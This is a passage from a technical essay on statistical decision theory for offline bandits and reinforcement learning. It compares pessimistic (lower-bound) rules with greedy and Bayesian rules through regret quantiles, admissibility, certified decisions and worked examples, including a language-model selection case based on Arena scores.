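If the average is within three prior standard deviations of the prior mean, this shift is at most 1.5 standard errors. Adding the 1.645 for the quantile gives at most 3.15, and the proof of the upper bound still holds because it does not require $\alpha$ to be independent of the data. The inequality with $2b_*$ holds whenever the error bars are correct, whether they come from confidence or credible intervals, so it does not distinguish between the bounds either.

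The theorem requires at least one observation of every option, so it doesn't apply to untried options, where the two bounds differ most. Opocher reviews a result by Stoye that covers them. Suppose a familiar option is known to be worth $w$ and an untried one could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Trying the new option with probability $q$ gives a largest regret of either $qw$, if the new option is worth 0, or $(1-q)(1-w)$, if it is worth 1. The larger of these is smallest at $q=1-w$.

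With $w=0.7$, the minimax-regret rule therefore tries the new option 30% of the time and has a maximum regret of 0.21. A rule based on a confidence bound never tries it and has a maximum regret of 0.30. A rule based on a posterior quantile depends on the prior. Under the optimistic Beta(18, 2) prior, the quantile is 0.774, so the rule always tries the new option and has a maximum regret of 0.70. For untried options, the confidence-bound rule has a lower maximum regret than a quantile rule with an overoptimistic prior whenever the familiar option is worth more than one half, but neither rule minimises maximum regret.

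## Does pessimism reduce regret if the posterior is right?

Minimax regret ranks decision rules by their worst-case regret, however good the prior is. A Bayesian who trusts the posterior can instead ask how much regret is likely given this dataset. The answer depends on whether the rule guards against low reward or high regret. The posterior quantile used so far is a reward quantile, meaning a low quantile of an option's value. A regret quantile is the amount that regret stays below with posterior probability $1-\delta$.

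The two can disagree even with two options. Suppose a safe option is known to be worth 0 and a risky one has a normal posterior with mean 1.28 and standard deviation 1. At $\delta=0.1$:

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% reward quantile | 0 | 0 |
| 90% regret quantile | 2.56 | 0 |
| Expected regret | 1.33 | 0.05 |

The reward quantiles tie because the risky option's mean advantage of 1.28 standard deviations equals the penalty at this level. But the risky option is better with probability 0.90, and choosing the safe option carries a 10% chance of regret above 2.56. If the risky option's mean were 1.2 instead, the pessimistic rule would choose the safe option, even though the regret quantile would be 2.48 for the safe option and 0.08 for the risky one.

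With two options and a normal posterior, choosing the option with the higher mean, as the greedy rule does, gives the lower regret quantile at every $\delta$ below one half. Let the second option's advantage over the first have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and let $z$ be the normal quantile for $1-\delta$. The regret quantile is $m+zs$ for choosing the first option and $-m+zs$ for choosing the second, or zero if these are negative.

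The greedy rule minimizes expected regret with any number of options. Expected regret is the average value of the best option minus the average value of the chosen one, and only the second term depends on the choice. A decision maker who trusts the posterior and wants low expected regret should therefore not subtract any penalty.

### Bounding the regret quantile

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, study the regret quantile with more options. Each of $k$ options has $d$ known features, and its value is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights $\theta$. The posterior for $\theta$ is normal. A policy $\pi$ may randomise, and its value $r(\pi;\theta)$ is the average over its random choice. Their target is

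$$\mathfrak R_\delta(\pi)=\mathrm{VaR}_{1-\delta}\Big[\max_a r(a;\theta)-r(\pi;\theta)\Big],$$

where VaR, or value at risk, is the finance term for a high quantile of a loss. They call this quantity Bayesian regret.

The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so there is no simple formula for this quantile. Petrik and colleagues bound it from above in two ways. Let $m_a$ and $s_a$ be the posterior mean and standard deviation of the amount by which option $a$ beats the policy. Both bounds have the form

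$$\mathfrak R_\delta(\pi)\;\le\;\max_a\,\big(m_a+c\,s_a\big)$$

but use a different multiplier $c$:

1. The first bound gives each option a failure probability of $\delta/k$ and applies the union bound. Here $c$ is the normal quantile for $1-\delta/k$, which is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$.
2. The second takes the worst case over an ellipsoid that holds $1-\delta$ of the posterior probability for $\theta$. Here $c$ is the square root of the chi-squared quantile with $d$ degrees of freedom, which grows roughly as $\sqrt d$.

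With $\delta=0.1$, the first multiplier is 2.33 for ten options and 3.09 for 100. The second is 2.79 for four features, however many options there are. With 50 options and 50 features, the first is 2.88 and the second is 7.95, so counting options gives a much smaller multiplier.

Petrik and colleagues also prove a lower bound to show that the first upper bound is nearly tight. Suppose the policy always picks an option of known value, and the other $k-1$ options are independent with the same mean and standard deviation. The regret quantile is at least $m+cs$, where $c$ is the normal quantile for $(1-\delta)^{1/(k-1)}$. For ten options, $c$ is 2.27, compared with 2.33 in the upper bound. The published theorem also allows the chosen option to be uncertain, but its proof wrongly treats the other options' advantages as independent, even though they are all measured against the same uncertain value.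 The lower bound also doesn't cover randomised policies.

### BRMOB and why it randomises

Their algorithm, BRMOB ("Bayesian regret minimization for offline bandits"), chooses the policy with the lowest upper bound. It has three steps:

1. Take the smaller of the two multipliers.
2. Find the choice probabilities that minimise the largest $m_a+c\,s_a$. This is a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly.
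3. Optionally, divide $\delta$ unequally among the options to tighten the bound for the current policy, solve again, and keep the policy with the lowest bound found.

Randomising here serves to hedge, not to explore as it usually does, because nothing more will be learned. If a safe option is worth 0 and a risky one has posterior mean 0 and standard deviation 1, choosing either gives a 90% regret quantile of 1.28. An even split loses half the difference between their values, whichever turns out better, so its 90% regret quantile is 0.82.

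The hedge works only if the loss is actually averaged over the options, as when a recommender system shows each option to half of its users. If an agent tosses a coin once and acts once, the 90% quantile of its regret after the toss is still 1.28. $\mathfrak R_\delta$ does not reflect this because it averages over the coin toss before taking the quantile.

### A class of problems where the penalty hurts

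The pessimistic rule in the comparison is FlatOPO, from *Multi-Task Off-Policy Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2022). It picks the option that maximizes the posterior mean minus $\beta$ posterior standard deviations, with $\beta=\sqrt{5d\ln(1/\delta)}$. Hong and colleagues call this score a lower confidence bound, but it is Bayesian. FlatOPO is the baseline for their main method, which learns a shared prior from related tasks.

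Petrik and colleagues construct, for any $\beta$, a set of problems in which this kind of rule does badly. One option is known to be worth 0. The other $k-1$ are independent, with posterior standard deviation $\sigma$ and mean $\beta\sigma$. All penalised scores are then zero, and the theorem assumes that the rule breaks the tie in favour of the safe option. With ten options, $\sigma=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\beta=1.28$, the exact figures are roughly:

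| Policy | 10% reward quantile | 90% regret quantile | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0 | 3.55 | 2.77 |
| One risky option (greedy) | 0 | 2.93 | 1.49 |
| Even split over nine risky options | 0.85 | 2.15 | 1.49 |

The safe option has the highest regret because one of the nine others almost certainly turns out much better. The split does best on both quantiles, so even someone who cares only about the reward quantile should diversify if the decision allows it.

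The theorem itself gives only bounds. The pessimistic rule's regret quantile is at least $\beta\sigma$ plus a term that grows slowly with $k$, and the greedy rule's is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)}$. For ten options, these bounds separate the two rules only if $\beta$ is above about 2.3. The paper gives a threshold of about 1.15, which doesn't follow from its own inequality. FlatOPO's penalty in this example is 10.7, far above both thresholds.

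A penalty can also lower the regret quantile. If the nine risky options have a mean of 0.3 instead of 1.28, a penalty of 1.28 still leads to the safe option, whose regret quantile is now 2.57, while the greedy rule's is still 2.93. Picking one uncertain option among many adds that option's own uncertainty to the regret, which here raises the quantile by more than the 0.3 advantage in mean lowers it. The greedy rule still has the lower expected regret.

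### The experiments and the size of the penalty

Petrik and colleagues compared BRMOB, without its optional third step, with FlatOPO, the greedy rule and a sampling method. The sampling method draws 4,000 values of $\theta$ from the posterior and picks the single option with the lowest estimated regret quantile. All problems were synthetic, with normal priors and $\delta=0.1$, and the results are averages over 100 runs with growing datasets. There were three kinds of problem:

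- 5 or 50 unrelated options with a prior mean of zero
- 50 unrelated options whose prior means rise from 1 to about 7
- 10, 50 or 100 options described by four random features

BRMOB had the lowest regret quantile overall, especially when the posterior was wide, and performed worst when there were many more options than features. The greedy rule clearly beat FlatOPO.

We can learn little about reward quantiles from that last result, because FlatOPO's penalty is so large. It subtracts 7.6 posterior standard deviations with five features and 24 with 50, while the 10% quantile subtracts only 1.28. The penalty formula comes from an ellipsoid that makes the bound hold for every combination of features at once, and the ambiguity sets for sequential problems are wide for the same reason. In their experiments, Hong and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.1 standard deviations because it worked well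 in early tests. That corresponds to a failure probability of 0.46, which is almost the greedy rule.

Petrik and colleagues report that no value of $\beta$ they tried made FlatOPO better than the greedy rule. This is the stronger evidence, although it concerns averages over these particular problems.

With 50 options and 50 features, BRMOB's guaranteed regret is about 48 times smaller than FlatOPO's, but Petrik and colleagues attribute a factor of $\sqrt d$, about 7 here, to their tighter analysis rather than the algorithm. Their proof also bounds BRMOB's regret by evaluating the upper bound at the greedy policy, so the greedy rule has the same guarantee.

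### What the argument assumes

The case against the penalty holds only if regret is the right loss. Petrik and colleagues accept this in an appendix, where they show that a penalised score is exactly optimal for someone who must pick one option and wants the highest reward quantile under a normal posterior. The right penalty is then the normal quantile, which is 1.28 at $\delta=0.1$. FlatOPO uses a loose upper bound on that quantile instead.

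The result also depends on the posterior being right. The experiments computed regret by sampling from the same posterior that the algorithms used, so the measured regret could not include losses caused by an overoptimistic prior. A penalty gives some protection against such errors, whereas the greedy rule uses the posterior mean without adjustment. BRMOB's hedging also gives some protection, but only against uncertainty that the posterior includes.

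### Acting on one sample from the posterior

The other defence of pessimism is that the data need to cover only a good policy, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) also notes. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) shows that a Bayesian can get a similar guarantee without computing a lower bound.

Their simplest method, posterior sampling, draws one model of the world from the posterior and follows the policy that is best in that model. Write $\pi^*$ for the policy that is best in the true model, $\hat\pi$ for the sampled one, $V$ for true value and $L$ for any lower bound computed from the data. Then

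$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*)\big]+\big[L(\pi^*)-L(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[L(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Given the data, the true model and the sampled model have the same distribution, so $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ do too, and the middle bracket averages to zero. The last bracket is zero or negative whenever the lower bound holds. This leaves the amount by which $L$ underestimates the best policy's value, plus a small term for datasets in which the bound fails. The lower bound appears only in the proof, so the guarantee holds for the tightest valid bound, even if nobody knows how to compute it.

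The same guarantee covers a greedy rule that maximises posterior expected value, because no other rule has lower expected regret. In the first example, posterior sampling takes the risky option 90% of the time and has an expected regret of 0.18, compared with 0.05 for the greedy rule. Sampling is attractive because planning in one model is often much easier than planning for the average over all models.

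This doesn't contradict the failures of the greedy rule under minimax regret, because there the rule used raw averages instead of posterior means.

Uehara and Sun also weaken the coverage requirement in this guarantee by averaging it over the prior. Suppose 99% of the logged data comes from one option and 1% from another, and the prior gives each an even chance of being best. The coverage ratio is one divided by the best option's share of the data. It is about 1 if the first option is best and 100 if the second is, so it averages about 50. If the second option were missing from the data, the average would be infinite and the guarantee would be vacuous. The data must therefore cover every option that could be best under the prior.

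For larger problems, Uehara and Sun use a gradual version called PS-PO. It draws a new model at every step and improves the policy slightly under that model. The sampled models are similar where data are plentiful but differ elsewhere, so the policy can't keep exploiting any one model's errors.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the Bayesian guarantee weak because it holds only on average over the prior. They prove a frequentist guarantee for a different method, which samples value functions instead of models. To prove it, they use a prior that favours low values, which makes the method pessimistic.

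### Removing the penalty in practice

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested the Bayesian approach on simulated robots. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, maximises average return over 100 learned models, which are used to approximate the posterior. On one group of 12 walking and running tasks, it roughly matched leading pessimistic methods, averaging 80.1 against 83.6 for the best of them. It was further behind on most other groups of tasks.

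They also added a penalty for disagreement between the models and varied its weight. Average scores on two groups of tasks were:

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

Small penalties made little difference on average in the first group, and large ones lowered average scores in both. There were big exceptions, such as a hopping-robot dataset on which a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Ni and colleagues had also tuned the other settings for a penalty of zero, which favours the results without a penalty. NEUBAY did worst relative to its competitors on data from a narrow range of behaviour, where pessimism should help most.

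The algorithm also includes some caution, since it stops a simulated run when the models disagree more than they ever do on the logged data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also drops the uncertainty penalty and reports better results than earlier methods, but it penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy. Both results suggest that explicit penalties are often larger than necessary, but neither shows that an agent can do without some limit on how far it strays from the data.

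NEUBAY has a further advantage when it can choose repeatedly. Ni and colleagues let the agent choose 100 times between two options, one of which was missing from the log. It tried the unknown option briefly and then kept whichever was better. It lost little if the unknown option was worse and gained a lot if it was better, while a heavily penalised agent never tried it. This argument for trying the unknown option would fail if the first trial could do irreversible damage.

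### Choosing between the two targets

Petrik and colleagues point out that the reward quantile can be read as regret measured against a fixed benchmark of zero. Ordinary regret is measured against the best option in hindsight.

Regret is a suitable criterion when a missed benefit counts as much as a harm of the same size. This is the case for a hospital choosing between two established treatments, because patients lose as much from missing the better treatment as from getting the worse one. If the hospital trusts its posterior, it should minimise expected regret, which means using the greedy rule. The regret quantile is useful if the hospital must also promise that the loss from a wrong choice will probably stay below some limit.

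A reward quantile suits a decision whose outcome must not fall below some minimum, such as a reserve that must not run out or a service that must not get worse than it is now. In these cases, missing a gain matters less than falling below the minimum. Regret can be high, as it was for the safe option (3.55), but someone who cares about the minimum may accept it.

A reward quantile can also depend on risks that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose option A has a mean of 0 and no risk of its own, and option B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. At $\delta=0.1$ their reward quantiles are 0 and −0.78, so the pessimistic rule picks A. A market shock with a standard deviation of 3 that affects both options equally changes the quantiles to −3.84 and −3.55. The rule then picks B, although the difference between the options is unchanged.

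This is sensible if total wealth must stay above a floor. If the aim is to do at least as well as the current system, the designer should take the quantile of the difference from that system, because the shared shock then cancels out. With A as the current system, the quantile of B's difference from A is −0.78 with or without the shock, so the rule keeps A.

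## Is a pessimistic rule admissible, and is it still reasonable once the data are known?

Minimax regret, expected regret and reward quantiles can each favour a different rule. Admissibility is a weaker test, which a rule fails only if some other rule does at least as well for every possible truth and better for at least one.

The test uses the risk function, which extends the expected regret of the minimax criterion to any loss $L$:

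$$R(\theta,\text{rule})=\mathbb E_\theta\big[L(\theta,\ \text{action chosen from } D)\big].$$

One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one $\theta$. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. The same rules are admissible whether the loss is negative reward or regret, because the two differ by a constant for a fixed $\theta$.

Natural rules can be inadmissible. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give the example of predicting the next trial from $k$ successes in $n$. The obvious forecast is the observed rate $k/n$. Under logarithmic loss, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome, so it is infinite if that probability was 0. After $n$ successes in $n$ trials, the observed rate gives a failure probability 0. A failure can follow $n$ successes at any true rate strictly between 0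 and 1, so the expected loss is infinite at all these rates. The forecast $(k+\frac12)/(n+1)$ always has a finite expected loss, so it dominates the observed rate when the true rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

Some bad rules are admissible, however. For example, a rule that ignores the data and always picks option 1 is admissible if option 1 might be the only best option. If it is, this rule has no regret, while any rule that sometimes picks another option has some.

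### Wald's complete class theorem

A Bayes rule minimises risk averaged over a prior. The complete class theorem of Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, connects Bayes rules to admissibility. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) states it under three conditions:

- The set of possible truths is compact, which for a list of numbers means closed and bounded.
- Every rule's risk changes continuously with the truth.
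- The set of achievable risk functions is closed from below, so that some rule matches or beats any limit of achievable risk functions.

Then for every rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher for any truth.

The case of two possible truths shows why an admissible rule is a Bayes rule. Each rule is a point on a plane whose coordinates are its risks under the two truths. Tossing a weighted coin to choose between two rules can give any point on the line segment between them, so the achievable points form a convex set. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this set. A straight line can touch the set at that point without crossing it, and the slope of the line gives the prior probabilities under which the rule is a Bayes rule.

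In the other direction, *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that a rule is admissible if it is the only Bayes rule for some prior. Any rule that dominated it would have an average risk at least as low under that prior, and so would be a second Bayes rule.

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, explain that with finitely many possible truths and finite losses, every admissible rule is Bayes, and every Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives each possible truth positive probability. Both can fail when the truth is a vector of unbounded numbers. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes how Lucien Le Cam extended the theorem to unbounded losses and non-compact sets of decisions.

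The theorem applies to options A and B, because their success rates lie between 0 and 1 and every rule's risk is a polynomial in those rates. So some Bayes rule is at least as good as the pessimistic rule at every pair of rates. But the theorem does not establish whether the pessimistic rule is itself a Bayes rule.

### Why using a prior is not enough

A posterior quantile rule uses a prior, but the Bayes rule for expected reward under that prior is the greedy rule. The theorem therefore does not directly support the quantile rule.

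Changing the loss function does not quite make the theorem apply to the pessimistic rule. For a given dataset, let $q^*$ be the highest posterior quantile among the options. The option with that quantile is worth at least $q^*$ with probability $1-\delta$, and no other option is more likely to reach $q^*$. The pessimistic choice therefore minimises the probability of falling below $q^*$. But a loss based on $q^*$ changes with the data, and the theorem requires a loss that depends only on the truth and the action.

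*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two decision makers with normal posteriors whose losses do lead to a penalty. One is risk-averse. If it can split its choice among options in any proportion, its best split maximises the posterior mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation, although the multiple depends on the data. If it must pick a single option, there may be no such multiple. Suppose three options have means of 0, 1 and 2.5 and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. With the utility function $1-e^{-5x/8}$, the middle option is best. But no penalty of $k$ standard deviations selects it, because ranking it above the first option requires $k$ to be at most 1, and ranking it above the third requires $k$ to be at least 1.5.

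The other decision maker publishes an estimate of the chosen option's value, and their loss includes the error in that estimate as well as any regret. The average absolute error of a normal estimate is 0.80 standard deviations, so a penalty of 1.645 standard deviations is right if each unit of error is as bad as 2.06 units of lost value. This would suit an organisation that bases its budget on its own forecasts, but it is an unusual reason for caution.

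### One treatment: admissible, but under a shifting prior

With one uncertain treatment and a normal estimate $Y$, every rule of the form "treat if $Y$ exceeds $T$" is admissible. Karlin and Rubin proved a general version of this result in the 1950s. For this problem the argument is short:

1. Take any rule, and choose $T$ so that the threshold rule treats equally often when the true effect is zero.
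2. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the threshold rule then treats at least as often when the effect is positive, and at most as often when it is negative.
3. Its regret is therefore no higher at any effect, so only another threshold rule could dominate a threshold rule. But a lower threshold does better for positive effects and worse for negative ones, so none does.

The greedy rule ($T=0$) and the pessimistic rule ($T=1.645\sigma$) are thus both admissible. So is an optimistic rule that treats whenever $Y$ exceeds $-1.645\sigma$.

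The pessimistic rule is also the greedy Bayes rule for a suitably sceptical prior. Give the effect the prior $N(-m,\tau^2)$. The posterior mean is

$$\frac{\tau^2Y-\sigma^2m}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is positive exactly when $Y>m\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This threshold equals $1.645\sigma$ if

$$m=\frac{1.645\,\tau^2}{\sigma}.$$

The prior therefore has to change with the size of the trial. If the noise per person has a standard deviation of 10 and $\tau=1$, then:

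| People in the trial | $\sigma$ | Prior mean | Prior probability of a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | −0.82 | 21% |
| 100 | 1 | −1.64 | 5% |
| 400 | 0.5 | −3.29 | 0.05% |

Planning a larger trial should not make anyone this much more pessimistic about a job-training programme. So scepticism can justify the 5% rule at one sample size, but not as a general policy.

Greater concern about harm is a better justification. With a flat prior, the posterior after an estimate of $1.645\sigma$ is $N(1.645\sigma,\sigma^2)$. The expected benefit is $1.666\sigma$, counting harmful effects as zero, and the expected harm is $0.021\sigma$, counting beneficial effects as zero. Someone who weighs harm about 80 times as heavily as an equal benefit is therefore indifferent at this threshold, whatever $\sigma$ is. Minimax regret requires a weight of the same order, 102.

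### Several options with unequal data

The same approach works for more options. Let option $i$ have a normal estimate $X_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, independent of the others, and suppose the rule picks the highest $X_i-k\sigma_i$. Choose any $c>0$ and any $\mu_0$, and give option $i$ the prior $N(\mu_0-ck\sigma_i,\ c\sigma_i^2)$. Its posterior mean is

$$\frac{\mu_0-ck\sigma_i+cX_i}{1+c}=\frac{\mu_0}{1+c}+\frac{c}{1+c}\,(X_i-k\sigma_i).$$

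Ranking options by posterior mean then gives the same order as ranking them by $X_i-k\sigma_i$. Ties have probability zero, so the pessimistic rule is the only Bayes rule for this prior and is therefore admissible.

The proof works for any $k$, including zero and negative values, so admissibility cannot distinguish pessimistic rules from greedy or optimistic ones here. Minimax regret could not distinguish them either, up to logarithmic factors.

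The prior shows what a penalty assumes. Suppose one option has 100 observations and another has 10, and the noise in each observation has standard deviation one. With $k=1.645$ and $c=1$, the prior mean of the rarely tried option is 0.36 lower than that of the other. Someone could honestly believe this if people mostly test what they expect to work, but the prior is hard to defend if the sample sizes are arbitrary.

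The proof assumes that the values can be any real numbers, so it doesn't cover the case where they must lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the penalties are fixed in advance, but for success counts the Clopper–Pearson bound and the posterior quantile both subtract amounts that depend on the outcomes.

### Judging decisions by their certificates

Expected loss is not the only basis for comparing rules. Andrews and Chen consider an analyst who must recommend an action $a(D)$ together with a certificate $U(D)$, an upper bound on its loss that satisfies

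$$P_\theta\big(L(a(D),\theta)\le U(D)\big)\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

They compare certified decisions only by how tight the certificates are. One certified decision weakly dominates another if, whatever the truth is, its certificate is no more likely than the other's to exceed any given level.

One way to obtain a certificate is to build a confidence set, pick the action with the smallest worst-case loss over it, and report that loss. Andrews and Chen prove that nothing is gained by looking further:

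1. Take any certified decision. For each dataset, collect all truths for which the recommended action's loss is within the certificate.
2. This collection contains the actual truth whenever the certificate holds, so it is a confidence set with coverage of at least $1-\delta$.
3. The recommended action's worst-case loss over the set is at most the certificate. Picking the action with the smallest worst-case loss can only keep or tighten it.

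Worst-case decisions over confidence sets form an essentially complete class, meaning that for any certified decision, the class contains one that weakly dominates it. If no action attains the minimum, the result holds to within an arbitrarily small margin. The theorem doesn't determine which confidence set to use.

If the loss is one minus the chosen option's value and the confidence set consists of joint lower bounds for all options, the worst-case decision is the pessimistic rule. This shows that the common procedure of picking the option with the highest estimate and then reporting its lower bound is wasteful.

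Suppose option 1 has an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10, and option 2 has an estimate of 0.66 with a standard error of 0.02. If the estimates are independent, subtracting 1.955 standard errors from each gives lower bounds of 0.505 and 0.621, which both hold with probability 0.95. The common procedure recommends the option with the highest estimate, option 1, and guarantees 0.505. The pessimistic rule recommends the option with the highest bound, option 2, and guarantees 0.621. With the same bounds, the pessimistic rule can never guarantee less than the common procedure, because it always reports the highest bound. An analyst who still wants to recommend option 1 could subtract the same amount from both estimates instead, which would raise the guarantee for option 1 to 0.536.

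Under a flat prior, option 1 still has the higher expected value, by 0.04, and the greedy rule that picks it is admissible by expected loss if values are unrestricted. But the greedy rule combined with that certificate is dominated as a certified decision. Polson and Zantedeschi argue more generally that admissibility depends on the criterion. They construct prediction systems that are admissible by expected loss but not by a coverage criterion, and others for which the reverse is true.

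Andrews and Chen get a sharper result with a single treatment. If the loss is lost reward, the best certified decision is to treat when $Y$ exceeds $1.645\sigma$, with a guaranteed benefit of $Y-1.645\sigma$. This is the conventional 5% rule, whereas unweighted minimax regret selects the greedy rule.

### Routing queries and dividing budgets

Andrews and Chen use certificates to choose a language model, based on scores from Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. The data are from August 24, 2026 and cover 394 models, 218 of them non-proprietary. On raw scores, every method recommended the model with the highest estimate, Claude Fable overall and Kimi K3 among non-proprietary models. The guaranteed scores differed by at most four points.

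Andrews and Chen then subtracted a penalty for price, after estimating from market shares that customers would pay about $9.24 per million tokens for 100 extra points. Among non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 had the highest estimate, but Mimo 2.5 was close behind with a much smaller standard error. Methods that maximise a joint lower bound selected Mimo 2.5 and gave tighter guarantees than methods that had to give a guarantee for the model with the highest estimate. When Andrews and Chen halved or doubled the weight on price, all the methods agreed again. The choice of method usually made little difference, but it mattered when the leading estimate was imprecise and close to the next one. The calculations treat errors in different models' scores as independent, which is only approximately true when the scores come from head-to-head comparisons.

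Chernozhukov and colleagues study the rule that maximises a joint lower bound and call it "policy learning with confidence". Its penalty is a quantile of the largest standardised error over the whole menu, so the reported bound holds for the selected policy without a further correction. They use it to divide a budget among US social programmes, based on estimates of the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government cost:

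| Recipients | Rule | Allocation | Estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | Greedy | Holistic Wrap-around Services | 1.39 | −2.14 |
| Over 25 | Pessimistic | 97% Medicaid for single adults, 3% job training | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | Greedy | Head Start | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| 25 and under | Pessimistic | 51% Head Start, 49% Wisconsin Scholars Grant | 1.64 | 0.76 |

For the older group, the pessimistic choice has an estimated benefit 0.22 lower, but it avoids relying on an estimate with a standard error of 1.11. For the younger group, the estimates for both leading programmes are imprecise, and the gain comes from dividing the money between them.

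The penalty for the older group is about 3.2 standard errors, because the bound covers every possible division of the budget. A posterior quantile under a flat prior would subtract only 1.645 standard errors. By a rough calculation, maximizing that quantile would still put about 95% of the older group's budget into Medicaid and about 60% of the younger group's into Head Start. The two criteria lead to similar allocations here but give quite different guarantees.

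A policy's value and the precision of its estimate can conflict even in large samples. Ponomarev and Semenova (2024), in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning*, construct a case in which treating everyone is slightly worse than the best policy but much easier to measure. Treating everyone has the higher expected lower bound whenever the treatment effect in each group is smaller than about $1.645/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 people, this threshold is about 0.016, for outcomes with standard deviations between 1 and about 3. As the sample grows, the conflict occurs only for smaller and smaller effects, so an agent that misses the best policy for this reason loses little.

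### Acting on someone else's certificate

A certificate can protect a decision maker who can't check the analysis. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a default action has a known loss $C$. The decision maker adopts the analyst's recommendation only if its certificate is at most $C$. If the certificate holds, adoption costs no more than the default. If it fails, which has a probability of at most $\delta$, the loss is at most 1. The expected loss is therefore at most

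$$C+\delta(1-C).$$

With $C=0.30$ and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.335, modestly above the default's loss. The limit is far less reassuring when the default is very safe, since with $C=0.001$ and the same $\delta$ it is about 0.051, or 51 times the default's loss. Keeping the possible increase below a tenth of the default's loss in that case would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0001.

The bound holds for any valid certificate, even a useless one, so the analyst need not be skilled or share the decision maker's aims. Andrews and Chen also consider a decision maker who balances this worst case against a prior that favours adoption. The best rule is then to adopt fully when the certificate is at most $C$, to adopt with a probability that falls as the certificate rises above $C$, and to reject beyond a limit. If the worst case has enough weight, the best rule is never to adopt.

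For losses without an upper limit, Andrews and Chen use a different certificate $U$, for which the expected ratio of the loss $L$ to $U$ is at most 1 whatever the truth is. When $U$ is at most $C$, the loss from adoption is at most $C$ times $L/U$, so the expected loss of the whole procedure is at most $2C$. For the very safe default, this bound is 0.002 instead of 0.051, provided that the analyst can produce a small enough certificate.

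### When a guarantee looks poor after the data arrive

Opocher points out that a frequentist guarantee covers the procedure, not the recommendation that a particular sample produces. The difference is clearest when the confidence set is empty. Suppose a harm cannot be negative, but noise gives an estimate of $-2.5\sigma$. The usual 95% interval runs from $-4.46\sigma$ to $-0.54\sigma$ and contains no possible value. If the true harm is zero, the interval falls entirely below zero in 2.5% of datasets. Any action would then count as perfect if judged by its worst case over the empty set.

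Less obvious failures occur in recognisable subsets, which are groups of datasets that an observer can identify and in which coverage is lower. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an evaluation uses a large test, with a standard error of 1, or a small one, with a standard error of 10, and everyone knows which was used. An analyst wants 95% coverage overall and the smallest average penalty. The rule that achieves this subtracts 2.5 from the estimate after a large test and 13.2 after a small one, an average of 7.8. Coverage is 99.4% after a large test but only 90.6% after a small one, so the small tests form a recognisable subset.

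Frequentists can reply by requiring 95% coverage separately for each test size. The penalties become 1.6 and 16.4, and their average rises to 9.0. This repair is convincing because the coin toss carries no information about the option's value. It is less clear what to do when the estimate itself reveals the problem.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, ask whether a decision maker would still want to follow a rule after seeing the data. They call a criterion dynamically consistent if the action it prescribes in advance is also optimal by the criterion used afterwards. Their main target is minimax regret. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people succeed under the existing treatment and 99 of 100 under a new one. If a fair coin assigned each person to a treatment, a minimax-regret rule compares the number of successes above one half in each group:

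$$100(0.99-0.5)-1000(0.55-0.5)=-1.$$

The result is negative, so the rule withholds a treatment with a 99% success rate in favour of one with 55%.

Lim and Park diagnose the problem using the least favourable prior, the prior against which the minimax rule is a Bayes rule. In this example, every such prior fixes the size of the difference between the two success rates at about 0.023. The estimated difference is 0.44, with a standard error below 0.02. A decision maker would have to hold an absurd belief to agree with the rule after seeing the data.

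A fair coin would almost never produce groups of 1,000 and 100, but less extreme cases occur in real data. Lim and Park reanalysed an experiment in Saudi Arabia that told some men how many others supported women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of 16 men who were not told. The minimax-regret rule would withhold the information. They found 18 subgroups in which the rule withheld the information although a one-sided test at the 10% level favoured giving it. The subgroups overlap and came from a search through many combinations of characteristics, so the individual tests are weak evidence that the information worked.

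Pessimistic rules avoid the anomaly in the first example. The Clopper–Pearson bounds are 0.95 for the new treatment and 0.52 for the old one, so the rule picks the new one. Worst-case decisions over confidence sets are dynamically consistent in Lim and Park's framework, but this holds by construction, because the framework lets the decision maker choose the worst case over the set as the criterion to apply after seeing the data. Someone who cares about expected reward could still object to the result, because following the 5% rule for a trial of 400 people means acting on a prior that puts the probability of a benefit at 0.05%.

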